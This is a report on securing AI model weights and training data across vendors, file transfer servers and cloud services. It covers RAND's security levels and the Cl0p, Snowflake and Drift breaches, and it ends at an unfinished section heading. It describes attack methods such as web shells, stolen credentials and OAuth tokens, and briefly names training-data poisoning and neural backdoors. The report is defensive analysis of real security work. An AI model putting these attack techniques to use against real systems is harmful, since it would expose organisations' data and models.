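# Protecting AI model weights from theft and tampering in file transfer, storage and vendor systems

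## What has to be protected, and the outside systems it passes through

An AI model like the ones behind chatbots is a collection of files. The largest files hold the model's weights, which are the numbers that training gradually adjusts until the output becomes useful. The weights and code together are enough to run the model. A frontier laboratory, a company that trains some of the most capable models of its time, usually keeps its weights secret because they are expensive to produce and because anyone with a copy can run the model without following the laboratory's rules. Weight security is a young branch of computer security that tries to stop outsiders and disloyal staff from copying or altering the weight files.

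Much of the difficulty lies outside the laboratory, because the files pass through other firms' software, other firms' storage and contractors on the way from raw data to paying customer. In a supply chain compromise, an attacker reaches a target through a supplier's product, service, staff or credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that let their holder act as a user or program). The standard example is the SolarWinds hack, discovered in 2020. Attackers hid a backdoor in the company's software updates, which its customers then installed. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, a researcher at the American policy institute RAND, said that some 18,000 organisations took the bad update and that the attackers then picked out more than 200 of them for closer attention, including Microsoft and the Pentagon.

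### What the files contain, and how big they are

Engineers commonly store each model weight as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes. A model with one trillion parameters, or weights, therefore takes up 2 terabytes (TB) and fits on a consumer hard drive. Models of that size are no longer unusual. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026), a paper on training methods, reports tests on an internal model with two trillion parameters.

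Training produces bulkier files. The computation occupies thousands of processors for months, and processors fail. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, cite a 54-day stretch of training for Meta's Llama 3 in which unexpected failures of processors and machines caused 419 of 466 interruptions. So that a crash does not wipe out weeks of work, the training software regularly saves a checkpoint: a copy of the model as it stands, with the extra data needed to carry on from that point. Most of the extra belongs to the optimiser, the algorithm that decides how far to move each weight at each step. The usual optimiser, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight, and standard practice also keeps a second, more precise copy of the weight itself. Using the accounting of Han and colleagues, the sum comes out like this:

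| Stored for each weight | Bytes | For one trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Working copy (16-bit) | 2 | 2 TB |
| Precise copy (32-bit) | 4 | 4 TB |
| Adam's two running averages (32-bit each) | 8 | 8 TB |
| Whole checkpoint | 14 | 14 TB |

*LLMTailor* (2026) gives the same ratio, with a checkpoint at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model. Other sources, including *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026), give a figure of 16 bytes per weight. That figure includes two bytes for gradients, the corrections that training recomputes at every step. Gradients take up memory during training, but a checkpoint can leave them out.

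These sizes assume Adam, 16-bit working weights and no compression, and a laboratory that makes other choices will often end up with smaller files. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 in July 2026, and *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) puts the download at 1.56 TB, little more than half a byte per weight. The model description in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* indicates that the published files use a reduced-precision format, which makes this possible. At that density, the trillion-parameter model would take up less than 0.6 TB. Anyone who relies on file size as a defence has to plan for the smallest copy that still works, which may be far smaller than the 14 TB checkpoint.

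The remaining asset is training data, which consists of text, code, images and worked examples that specialists write to order. It can be as large as a checkpoint (rumour put GPT-4's at more than 10 TB), but a laboratory has much less control over who else holds it.

### Why nobody can take back a stolen copy

A company cannot disable stolen weights the way it can cancel a stolen password. The thief has an exact copy that runs on their own machines, and retraining the original does not affect the copy.

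Someone who steals a model also avoids the cost of training it and pays only to run it, which is far cheaper. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the study that Nevo led, cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word). The thief can also get around the laboratory's safeguards. A laboratory watches for abuse at its API, the interface through which customers' programs send requests, but requests to a stolen copy don't pass through it. Training can make a model refuse dangerous requests, but further training can remove the refusals, as Nevo pointed out in the interview.

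Rodriguez raised the objection that the next generation of models will soon overtake a stolen one. Nevo accepted that this matters for competition between countries, though he thought a theft might still save a country years of work. He did not accept the objection for misuse, and he seems to be right, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its maker releases a better one. RAND counted one certain case by early 2024, and arguably a second, in which a leading model had leaked and could not be recovered.

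### From data vendor to customer

The trillion-parameter model starts as data, much of it from outside the laboratory. Laboratories scrape public sources, buy from commercial aggregators and download datasets from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share data and models. They also hire suppliers such as Mercor, which recruits specialists to write and grade examples. Large deliveries typically travel through shared cloud storage or through managed file transfer, the server software that organisations use to exchange large or sensitive files with outsiders. Attackers can copy or corrupt this data before there are any weights to steal.

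The next system is the training cluster, where cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google own many of the machines. Chip makers supply the processors and their built-in software, which Nevo warned that outsiders seldom audit. The cluster also runs many open-source packages. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* describes a system that saves checkpoints through a library built on the checkpoint code of PyTorch, a widely used open-source toolkit. The routine that writes the weights to disk therefore depends partly on outside code, and a malicious change to such a package would run in the one place where the weights are fully exposed.

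The checkpoints go from the cluster to storage. Han and colleagues report that training jobs commonly write them to remote systems that survive a power cut in the machine room, such as Amazon's S3 cloud storage. Their design keeps small, frequent updates in memory close to the processors and sends complete snapshots to the remote store. They tested it only on models of up to 40 billion parameters, but the same reasoning applies at any size, because the copy that has to survive a disaster is the most complete one and is sent furthest from the machines that made it.

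A finished model then moves to wherever customers will use it, which is often another company's cloud. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs Bedrock, a service that gives its clients access to models from many developers, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* lists models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, AWS deploys the models inside its own network, in a separate account for each developer that the developer cannot access. Documentation quoted in a 2024 thread on AWS's forum, *is there any documentation on how aws bedrock can be hipaa eligible*, describes an "escrow account" to which developers upload their models. This arrangement is meant to keep clients' prompts from the developer, but it also means that the developer has to trust AWS to guard a working copy of its model in a place that the developer's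 own staff cannot inspect.

Most customers send requests and receive answers without access to the weights, so the worst they can lose is a credential or their own data. A few run the model themselves. *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (Axios, 2025) reported in January 2025 that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to install a reasoning model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the American nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. That August the laboratory announced that OpenAI's o3 was running on Venado, on a classified network shared with researchers from its sister laboratories (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). The site is exceptionally well guarded, but OpenAI is not responsible for guarding it.

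Outside evaluators also get access, often before release. METR, a nonprofit, and the UK's AI Security Institute both test models for dangerous abilities, usually through an interface like the one customers use. Security testers may need more access. For its middle level of protection and above, RAND recommends that an elite external team attack the laboratory's defences with access to their design and code, which gives another outside party information worth stealing.

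People at every stage of this path also use ordinary office software for chat, documents, customer records and video calls. This software should not contain weights, but it does contain conversations about them and sometimes the credentials for the storage that holds them.

### Three different harms

Stolen weights give the thief a finished product, while stolen training data or methods are less immediately useful but in some ways more lasting. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND sequel to the 2024 study, uses the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that made language models far more usable. Someone who stole it before publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every model they trained from then on if they had the necessary computing power, data and engineers. Methods also take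 up little data. The sequel's experts worried most about people, and about leaks through casual conversation or a conference talk, which limits on network traffic would not prevent.

An attacker who tampers wants to insert something into the weights, the training data or a software package, and need not steal anything. Sherman (2025), in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, an Atlantic Council brief, divides the data side of AI into seven components, from training data to the software kits that developers build with. He finds that established security practice already covers many of the risks to these components, but that two do not fit. Poisoning is the planting of bad examples in the training data. A neural backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker builds into a model and can trigger after release. Access controls and encryption do not remove a poisoned example that arrived from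 a supplier through the proper channel. Sherman recommends filtering the data, testing the model's behaviour and applying "know your supplier", a phrase he borrows from finance.

### The main controls

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. Encryption at rest protects stored files, so a thief who copies the disk but not the key cannot read them. Encryption in transit protects data from eavesdroppers as it moves across a network. Encryption in use protects data while a processor works on it. It depends on a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of the processor whose memory is meant to be unreadable even to the machine's operator.

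In attestation, a machine's hardware signs evidence of which software the machine is running. A key server checks this evidence before it releases any secrets, so a machine with altered software never receives the key to the weights.

Segmentation divides a network so that a break-in to one part does not give access to the others. A laboratory that uses it keeps weight storage and office email in separate segments, with few, closely monitored connections between them.

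An egress limit caps how much data may leave a protected network, or how fast. With a cap of 100 GB a day, exfiltrating the 2 TB model (copying it out without authorisation) would take 20 days, which gives defenders time to notice. The compressed version would take about six days.

These tools work much better against some of the three harms than others. An egress limit helps prevent the theft of large files, but not the theft of an idea or the arrival of a poisoned file. The closest counterpart for tampering is model signing, which adds a cryptographic signature to model files. The signature shows who published the files and that they have not changed since they were signed, but not that they were sound at that point.

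### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

The shared vocabulary for all this comes largely from RAND's 2024 study. Nevo and his colleagues interviewed 32 experts: 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies (eight of them in information security), six security specialists from government and six from industry, four independent AI experts with experience at frontier companies and two authorities on insider threats. From the interviews and the literature they drew up a list of 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at weights, in nine categories:

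| Category | Vectors | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Attacking software that its owner has not updated |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Using exposed passwords or keys |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Deliberate backdoors in security products |
| Bypassing the security system | 3 | Finding a less secure second copy |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Compromising the machine-learning supply chain |
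| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps |
| Physical access | 7 | Entering the data centre |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Breaching a vendor that holds the data |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery |

The supply chain category covers services and equipment the laboratory uses, outside code it builds into its own, and vendors with access to its information. An attack through a third party can also fall under another category. For example, a stolen key to a cloud account is a credential problem, and a forgotten copy of the weights at a partner's site is a bypass.

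The experts then judged how feasible each vector was for five classes of attacker, which RAND calls operational capacities and numbers OC1 to OC5. Each class has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5. A defence against a vector goes into the level for the least capable attackers who could realistically use that vector, and each level includes the defences from the levels below it.

| Level | Whom it should stop | Resources per operation | Added protection for weights | Added demands on suppliers |
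|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Encryption on a best-effort basis | Check software's reputation before using it |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers; managed keys; encrypted transport | Review vendors' security |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | Use only through interfaces that hinder copying | Supply chain security to match the laboratory's own |
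| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Encryption in use; output limits built into hardware | Only approved applications, with evidence of how suppliers built them |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, years, $1 billion | Storage on a completely isolated network | In-house or extremely reliable providers only |

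RAND says only that a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attackers, or most of them, and that one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable and thought reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The scale has since been used to rate laboratories.

SL3 places a severe demand on suppliers. The laboratory's entire supply chain, including its air conditioning, must withstand a crime syndicate, just as the laboratory must. A laboratory has thousands of such dependencies and direct authority over almost none of them.

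RAND describes the feasibility scores as a "center of mass" of opinion, so they are not measurements. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but split widely on the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed strongly about limiting output from systems that hold weights, which some called incredibly useful and others called ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Supply chain attacks were among the categories where their feasibility estimates varied most. The later study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, which asked about the theft of methods, was clearer about these attacks. Its experts rated attacks through open-source software as highly feasible even for weak attackers, and attacks through hardware as much harder.

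RAND's 2024 study is also narrow in scope, covering the theft of weights but not training data, architecture (the model's structural design), source code or tampering. It focuses on weights because they concentrate the value of everything that went into them and are easier to guard. An architecture contains so little information that an engineer can memorize it, and many engineers need to know it. Training data often comes from public sources or from aggregators who can sell it to others. Weights are large and stored in known places, and hardly anyone needs to read them in full, because a researcher can work with a model through an interface that returns answers without releasing the file.

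The argument depends mostly on that last point. Nevo illustrated it with a laboratory head who is 98 per cent confident that each of 50 employees would not steal the weights. If all 50 can read the file and each decides independently, the chance that nobody steals it is 0.98 to the power of 50, or a little over a third. Every outside firm with a readable copy adds its own staff to the people who could steal it. So weights are easier to guard only while the laboratory keeps the number of readable copies small, and sending them through partners' clouds and customers' sites increases that number.

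The 2026 sequel extends the scale to methods, with 44 attack vectors and five levels that parallel the original ones. It also leaves out raw datasets, and it considers tampering only where it helps someone steal a method. Neither scale sets a level for protecting training data or for keeping a model free of tampering.

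## Breaches of file transfer software: Accellion, GoAnywhere, MOVEit and Cleo

Managed file transfer software has one of the longest records of mass theft among the outside systems that an AI company's files may pass through. Organisations use it to send payrolls, pension records, datasets and other files, and run it on servers that anyone on the internet can reach. Between December 2020 and December 2024, one criminal group, Cl0p, stole files from users of four of these products.

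Cl0p appeared in February 2019 as ransomware, a program that encrypts victims' files so that criminals can charge for the key. The main official account is *#StopRansomware* (2023), a joint advisory from the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. At first the group stole files as well as encrypting them, so it could also threaten to publish them. From 2021 it mostly stopped encrypting. *Unpacking the MOVEit Breach*, a running tally of victims by the security company Emsisoft, suggests it did so because a group that only copies files can steal from more organisations before the software's maker fixes the security flaw.

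### MOVEit Transfer, May 2023

Thousands of governments, banks and other organisations use MOVEit Transfer, made by the American company Progress Software. On 27 May 2023, the Saturday of a US holiday weekend, Cl0p began exploiting a zero-day in it, meaning a flaw that Progress did not yet know about and had no time to fix (CVE-2023-34362). The attackers could exploit the flaw without a customer's password if the MOVEit server was reachable from the internet.

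On each server, the intruders installed a web shell, a small program that takes commands disguised as ordinary web requests. The FBI and CISA call it LEMURLOOT. Its file name closely resembled that of a genuine MOVEit component. It could list the contents of the database behind the server, fetch a stored file by name, and read the settings for Microsoft's Azure cloud, where some customers kept their files. It could also create an administrator account made to look like a routine health check. The agencies warned that a victim who rebuilt the web server but kept the old database would still have the intruders' accounts.

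Progress warned its customers on 30 May and issued a patch the next day, according to Insurance Journal (2023). CISA added the flaw to its list of actively exploited vulnerabilities on 2 June, and Cl0p claimed responsibility on 6 June. Progress then patched two more critical flaws in the same product, CVE-2023-35036 on 9 June and CVE-2023-35708 on 15 June.

Cl0p encrypted nothing, so its victims' systems kept working. It demanded money for not publishing the data it had copied. It also announced that it had deleted whatever it took from governments, cities and police forces, but Emsisoft records that on 17 July it listed the British and Irish communications regulators among its victims. Even if Cl0p had kept its word, it could not have guaranteed that the data it held would stay private, because others could steal it. In September 2026 a rival group, ShinyHunters, claimed to have broken into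 Cl0p, defaced its website and taken its operational data (Palmer, 2026, *ShinyHunters Claim Hack of Rival Ransomware Gang Clop*). Experts cited in *‘Cyber criminal groups suffer from the same security weaknesses they routinely exploit’* (Kobie, 2026) warned that Cl0p's earlier victims would be in danger again if the data leaked.

### Counting the victims

Emsisoft's count of MOVEit victims, the best available, stood at 2,773 organisations and 95.8 million people on 28 June 2024. The company compiled it from breach notices, stock market filings, other public statements and Cl0p's website. TechTarget treats the tally as an estimate because nobody can trust a criminal group's list of its victims. The tally also counts some people more than once and may omit organisations that never disclosed a theft.

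The count took more than a year to reach that total. SecurityWeek reported that Emsisoft had found 597 organisations by early August 2023 and 988 by 24 August. A month later the count had passed 2,000, according to Vumetric's *Cl0p’s MOVEit attack tally surpasses 2,000 victim organizations* (2023), but the number of people affected had risen only from 59 million to a little over 60 million. This is probably because of a single supplier, the National Student Clearinghouse, an American non-profit that handles records for schools and colleges. It used MOVEit, and the thieves took data belonging to nearly 900 of those institutions.

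Nobody has published a full count of the organisations that Cl0p reached through a supplier. If Emsisoft's final tally includes all the Clearinghouse's schools, they make up almost a third of it. PBI Research Services, which works for pension funds and insurers, exposed several more organisations and millions of people, including 2.6 million through its client TIAA, a large American pension provider. Emsisoft also describes longer chains, in which an organisation had a vendor whose contractor had a subcontractor who used MOVEit. An organisation at the far end of such a chain could not have patched the server and may not have known it existed.

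### Accellion, GoAnywhere and Cleo

MOVEit was the third of the four breaches. The first was of Accellion's File Transfer Appliance, an old product near the end of its life, which Cl0p attacked from December 2020 using several zero-days. Here too, Cl0p planted a web shell that pulled data from the database behind the server. *Kiteworks urges customers to stop using platform* (Greig, 2026) names the University of Colorado, the Washington State Auditor, the aircraft maker Bombardier and the supermarket chain Kroger among the victims.

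Accounts of the number of victims differ. Greig reports dozens of high-profile companies, while *Kiteworks lifts shutdown advisory after 'credible threat intelligence' from federal authorities* (Otto, 2026) reports hundreds of organisations. Accellion said in February 2021 that fewer than 100 of the product's roughly 300 customers were victims. The higher figure may include organisations whose data those customers held.

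In late January 2023 the group attacked GoAnywhere, made by the American company Fortra, and claimed to have hit about 130 victims in ten days. It spent the following weeks sorting through the files and then sent ransom notes to senior executives. The FBI and CISA report no sign that the intruders moved from the GoAnywhere servers into the victims' wider networks.

The Cleo campaign came at the end of 2024. Cleo sells three related transfer products, and in October it released a fix for CVE-2024-50623. In early December the security firm Huntress found attackers breaking into servers that already had the fix. Cleo released a second fix, for CVE-2024-55956, within days. Cl0p claimed responsibility for the thefts in mid-December and was soon threatening more than 60 companies. The car rental company Hertz, one of the victims, did not confirm until February 2025 that its data had been stolen.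 Its notice to customers dates the exploitation to October and December 2024.

| Product | Thefts began | Flaw | Organisations affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion FTA | December 2020 | Several zero-days | Fewer than 100 direct customers, by Accellion's count |
| GoAnywhere | January 2023 | CVE-2023-0669 | About 130, by Cl0p's claim |
| MOVEit Transfer | May 2023 | CVE-2023-34362 | 2,773, including suppliers' clients |
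| Cleo | October to December 2024 | CVE-2024-50623, CVE-2024-55956 | More than 60, by Cl0p's claim |

The figures in the last column use different counting methods, so they are a poor guide to which campaign was worst. Only the MOVEit figure comes from a serious attempt to include the clients of the software vendor's clients.

### The same products in 2025 and 2026

Attackers exploited GoAnywhere again in September 2025, through CVE-2025-10035. Microsoft traced the exploitation to 11 September, a day before Fortra issued its first fix and a week before it published an advisory. Microsoft attributed the attacks to a different criminal group, Storm-1175. The earlier GoAnywhere thieves had stayed on the transfer server, but these intruders moved on to other machines and deployed ransomware in at least one case. Future attackers may also move beyond the server.

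In 2026 two makers took more drastic action than issuing a patch. Progress also owns ShareFile, a file-sharing service, and sells a component that lets ShareFile customers keep files on their own storage. On 10 July it suspended that component because of what it called a credible external threat, and on 14 July it restored access with a fix for a high-severity flaw. Poireault's *Progress Restores ShareFile Storage Access After Exploit Concerns* (2026) reported that Progress had confirmed exploitation of the flaw, but Progress told both Poireault and SecurityWeek that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to any customer's account or data. It withheld the flaw's identifier so that customers could patch before attackers learned the details. A week later NCSC Ireland's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Progress ShareFile Storage Zones Controller* (2026) warned of two critical flaws in the same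 component, CVE-2026-2701 and CVE-2026-2699. Progress had also reported a critical flaw in MOVEit Automation, CVE-2026-4670, in April.

Accellion changed its name to Kiteworks in October 2021. In late September 2026, American federal authorities warned the company that someone might be about to attack its customers' systems. Kiteworks asked all its customers to switch off their servers over the weekend, and it shut down the servers it hosted itself. Greig's early report said the shutdown lasted six hours, but The Hacker News' *Kiteworks Fixes Critical Flaw Found During Nine-Hour Precautionary Shutdown* (2026) later said nine.

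During the shutdown, the company's engineers found and fixed a critical flaw in Advanced Forms, a data collection tool used by about 50 customers. Kiteworks (2026) reported no evidence of compromise. According to Otto, the company would not identify the hacking group that prompted the warning. It is therefore unclear whether the shutdown prevented a breach like MOVEit's or whether no attack was coming. The shutdown was still reasonable given what the company knew, but it depended on a warning that the makers of MOVEit and GoAnywhere did not have in 2023. An AI laboratory that uses such a product for data deliveries needs to be able to do without it for a weekend.

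Attackers also exploit smaller file server products. In October, Arghire (2026) reported in *Exploitation Hits Rejetto HFS Vulnerability Discovered by AI* that attackers were exploiting CVE-2026-61500, a critical flaw that AI had found in HFS, a free file server. In December, CISA listed an HFS flaw as actively exploited, and The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit Rejetto HFS to Target Check Point Servers* (2026) describes how attackers used a compromised HFS server to support attacks on products from the security company Check Point. If AI makes flaws quicker to find, both developers and attackers will find more of them, and developers will also have to get every customer to install the fixes.

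Cl0p has also attacked other kinds of software. In the summer of 2025 it stole data from users of Oracle's E-Business Suite, which companies use for finance and personnel, and in late September it began sending them extortion emails. *Cl0p Ransomware Group Names Over 40 Victims of PTC Windchill Campaign* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the group named more than 40 alleged victims of a campaign against Windchill, which manufacturers use to store product designs. The list includes Shell and Philips. A listing on Cl0p's website does not prove that a company's data was stolen, but the choice of Windchill suggests that the group is interested in technical secrets as well as personal records.

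### One server with the files and the means to read them

The four campaigns followed the same path. A transfer server must be reachable from the internet so that outsiders can deliver and collect files. It stores files from many senders and must be able to decrypt each one when a legitimate recipient requests it. Anyone who controls the server's software can therefore read all of those files over the internet.

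That is why these products' encryption gave so little protection. Suppose a hospital sends a file to an insurer through MOVEit. Encryption in transit ends at the server, which decrypts the file as it arrives. For encryption at rest, the server then encrypts the file again with its own key and writes it to disk. When the insurer requests the file, the server fetches the key, decrypts the file and sends it over a new encrypted connection.

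Cl0p's web shell ran inside the MOVEit server, where the software decrypts stored files. The server decrypted files for the thieves as it did for customers, so they did not have to break any encryption. One of the detection rules that the FBI and CISA published for finding the web shell looks for a call to MOVEit's own routine for opening a file for decryption.

Keeping the key on a separate machine and making the server request it each time helps somewhat, because that machine can log requests, block a sudden flood of them and cut the server off once someone raises the alarm. But if the server can request any key at any time, an intruder who controls it can still read everything. The weakness is the server's standing permission to decrypt, wherever the key is stored. The later section on encryption and attestation covers how to make that permission conditional.

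Patching, the usual advice, helped some organisations. Insurance Journal quotes Eric Goldstein, then a senior CISA official, as saying that many MOVEit users installed the patch before anyone could exploit their servers. But the thefts began on 27 May and the patch came out on 31 May, so an organisation that Cl0p reached in those four days could have lost its files even if it installed the patch immediately. Many clients of the Clearinghouse could not protect themselves by patching because they had no MOVEit server.

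In the other campaigns, patches failed to protect customers for different reasons. Cleo customers who patched promptly in October 2024 were still open to attack in December. KPMG, which reviewed the Accellion theft for one of the victims, the Reserve Bank of New Zealand, found that Accellion had released a fix in December 2020 but that its email tool had failed to send the notices. The bank heard nothing until 6 January 2021, after the theft. Patching therefore limits how many organisations an attacker can reach, but those reached early need some other protection.

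### Which other controls would have helped

In these breaches, attackers stole business and personal records. No theft of a frontier laboratory's weights through file transfer software has been publicly reported. One reason may be that laboratories have cloud storage for weights and seldom put them on file transfer servers. In the GoAnywhere campaign, Cl0p copied files first and worked out afterwards what they contained, so it could have taken a model checkpoint if one had been on those servers. Training data is more exposed than weights because outside suppliers deliver it in large files.

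Encrypting files before upload would have made more difference in these breaches than any other control. The sender encrypts the file on its own machine with the recipient's public key, which anyone may know. Only the matching private key can decrypt the file, and the recipient keeps that key on a machine other than the transfer server. The server stores and forwards only the encrypted file. Cl0p would then have obtained files it could not read, along with their names, sizes and dates and the identities of the people exchanging them, which would have been an embarrassing but usually much smaller loss.

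Most of the victims would have found it hard to have files encrypted before upload so that only the recipient could read them. A server that cannot read a file cannot scan it for viruses or show a preview. A state agency that exchanges documents with thousands of members of the public cannot expect them all to manage keys, and a recipient who loses a private key loses access to the files. Some products offer to encrypt a file for the recipient after it reaches the server, which is easier but leaves a readable copy there for a time. Encrypting before upload is far easier for a laboratory that receives datasets from a few dozen suppliers, or sends a model to one partner, because it knows the other side and both sides employ engineers.

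PBI and the Clearinghouse had to read their clients' records to do their work, so encryption before upload would have protected those records only if the suppliers decrypted them somewhere other than the transfer server and did not put readable results back on it. Encryption also does not prevent tampering. Since the recipient's public key is not secret, an intruder on the server could replace a delivery with a different file encrypted with that key. The sender therefore needs to sign the file as well, and the recipient needs to check the signature against a key obtained through another channel.

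Keeping files for a shorter time is cheaper, and almost any organisation could do it. A transfer server is meant for moving files, but it easily becomes an archive when nobody deletes them. Suppose that senders upload the same amount every day, that the server deletes each file after a fixed number of days, and that a thief has access for four days, as Cl0p could have had before the MOVEit patch. If the server deletes files after 90 days, the thief gets the 90 days' worth already there and the four days' worth that arrive during the theft, or 94 in total. If it deletes them after one day, the thief gets five days' worth, about 95 per cent less.

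The estimate is less encouraging for weights, because a thief needs only one file. Suppose a laboratory sends a model through the server once a month and deletes it after a day. If a four-day intrusion falls at random in a 30-day month, the chance that it overlaps with the model's time on the server is about five in 30, or one in six. Without deletion, the overlap is certain. Deletion therefore cuts the risk sixfold and requires only a scheduled task, but a one-in-six chance of losing a frontier model is still too high. The risk is greater if the intruder waits for the next delivery. Deletion also has to cover backups and any copies the recipient has forgotten. Retention limits are therefore a good secondary safeguard for weights, though they can be the first safeguard for bulk records.

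Attestation in its usual form would probably have done little to protect MOVEit servers. The flaw was in the official software, so a vulnerable server would have passed the check and received its keys. The web shell might have been easier to catch, because it was an extra file that Progress had not supplied. A check made only at startup would miss a file added later, but a system that kept comparing every program with a list of approved fingerprints, and refused to run any that were not on it, might have blocked the web shell. The FBI and CISA recommend such a list, although they do not link it to attestation. The list would have to identify files by their contents, since the web shell's name was chosen to look familiar. Even then, an attacker might find a way to misuse the genuine software without adding a file.

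Network segmentation, as organisations usually practise it, would have made no difference to the GoAnywhere thefts of 2023, because everything the intruders wanted was in the part of the network they broke into. Separating the web server from the database would not have helped much in the MOVEit campaign either, because the web server needed access to the database to work. The GoAnywhere attacks of 2025 are a better argument for segmentation, since those intruders used the transfer server to reach other machines.

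Stricter limits on who can connect to the server would have helped in all of these breaches. An organisation can refuse connections from any address that does not belong to a known partner, or require partners to join a private network first. An attacker then cannot reach the flaw without first breaking into a partner. A laboratory with a short list of data suppliers can restrict access in this way, although a university that collects forms from the public cannot. The laboratory can also give each supplier a separate server, so that a break-in at one does not expose the other suppliers' deliveries. It should keep the weights in a network segment that the transfer server has no permission to read. If a model has to leave that segment for a partner's site, the laboratory should encrypt and sign it before it reaches any machine that outsiders can contact.

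## Stolen credentials for cloud storage and business software: Snowflake, Salesloft Drift and Anthropic

Cl0p exploited flaws in file transfer software to reach its victims' files, but an intruder with a valid password or token doesn't need such a flaw. In two large thefts, from customers of the data company Snowflake in 2024 and from users of the sales tool Drift in 2025, intruders used valid credentials to take data from services that were working as designed. In October 2026 a security startup entered some of Anthropic's business systems through weaknesses in other companies' software. Nobody has reported that any of these intruders reached a model's weights. They did reach the kinds of system where an AI company keeps datasets, customer records and staff conversations, and where people sometimes leave credentials for more valuable systems.

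### Snowflake customers, 2024

Snowflake runs a cloud data warehouse, a service in which companies store and query large collections of records. In 2024 a criminal group logged in to many customers' accounts, copied their data, advertised it on criminal forums and tried to extort money from the customers. Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that investigated, calls the group UNC5537 and published its findings on 10 June. Computer Weekly's *More than 160 Snowflake customers hit in targeted data theft spree* names the bank Santander and the ticket seller Ticketmaster among the victims.

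The group logged in with Snowflake customers' credentials and did not break into Snowflake's own systems. *Snowflake Users Targeted for Data Theft and Extortion* (Pernet, 2024) reports that the group had bought or obtained the credentials from infostealers. An infostealer is a malicious program that copies the passwords saved on an infected computer and sends them to its operator, who can use or sell them.

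Old passwords still worked because the owners had not changed them for years, according to This Week Health's *UNC5537 Targets Snowflake Customer Instances for Data Theft and Extortion*. The accounts also did not require a second login factor, such as a code from a phone or a hardware key. Mandiant found that they had no network restrictions, so they accepted logins from any internet address.

The usual figure for the damage is 165 organisations, but accounts differ on what it counts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Breaches Snowflake Customers, Victims Extorted* says that 165 organisations were warned they were potentially exposed, while Pernet says that 165 lost data. A later review by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, puts the criminals' gains at more than $2 million and repeats an allegation that the person behind the thefts was a software engineer in his twenties who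 worked with a few associates. If that is right, the attackers got into a large bank's data with far fewer resources than a state agency has.

Mandiant urged customers to protect their credentials better. They should have done so already, but when so many organisations leave out the same safeguard, the supplier's default settings are probably part of the cause. Snowflake could have refused password-only logins for everyone. CISA asks software makers to pledge to turn on a second login factor by default, and Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026), a guide for security teams, calls the pledge's commitments a reasonable minimum. The default matters because customers rarely protect every account. If a laboratory has 500 accounts on a storage service and protects 99 per cent of them with a second factor, old stolen passwords can still open the other five.

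### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift, a product of the sales software company Salesloft, puts an AI chat agent on a company's website. Many companies used a standard called OAuth to connect it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. An administrator approves the connection once. Salesforce then gives Drift an access token, which works like a temporary password, and a refresh token, which Drift can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires. Nobody has to enter a password or second factor again.

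An attacker stole these tokens from Drift and used them between 8 and 18 August 2025 to export large volumes of data from the Salesforce accounts of Drift's customers. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Several of them, including Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, sell security products. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August, after the known thefts had ended.

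Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) wrote the main official account, a Google advisory titled *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. They concluded that the attacker mainly wanted more credentials. After copying the data, the attacker searched it for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud and Snowflake access tokens. A customer database can contain these because it includes support cases, and people who ask for technical help sometimes paste a password or key into the message. A support case that contains a key to a storage account is therefore as sensitive as the account itself, but the sales software gives it no special protection.

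Google's first advisory, on 26 August, relayed Salesloft's view that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Two days later, Google reported that the attacker had also used tokens from Drift's email product to open a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It told every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. The damage to Workspace was limited because the tokens opened only the accounts connected to Drift, and the attacker could not move from those to colleagues' mailboxes.

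In November 2025, OpenAI announced a smaller data theft. An intruder at Mixpanel, its web analytics supplier, had exported names, email addresses and other account details of some API customers. According to the company's notice, the intruder did not enter OpenAI's systems or obtain prompts, passwords, API keys or payment details, and OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel.

### Why encryption at rest does not stop a valid login

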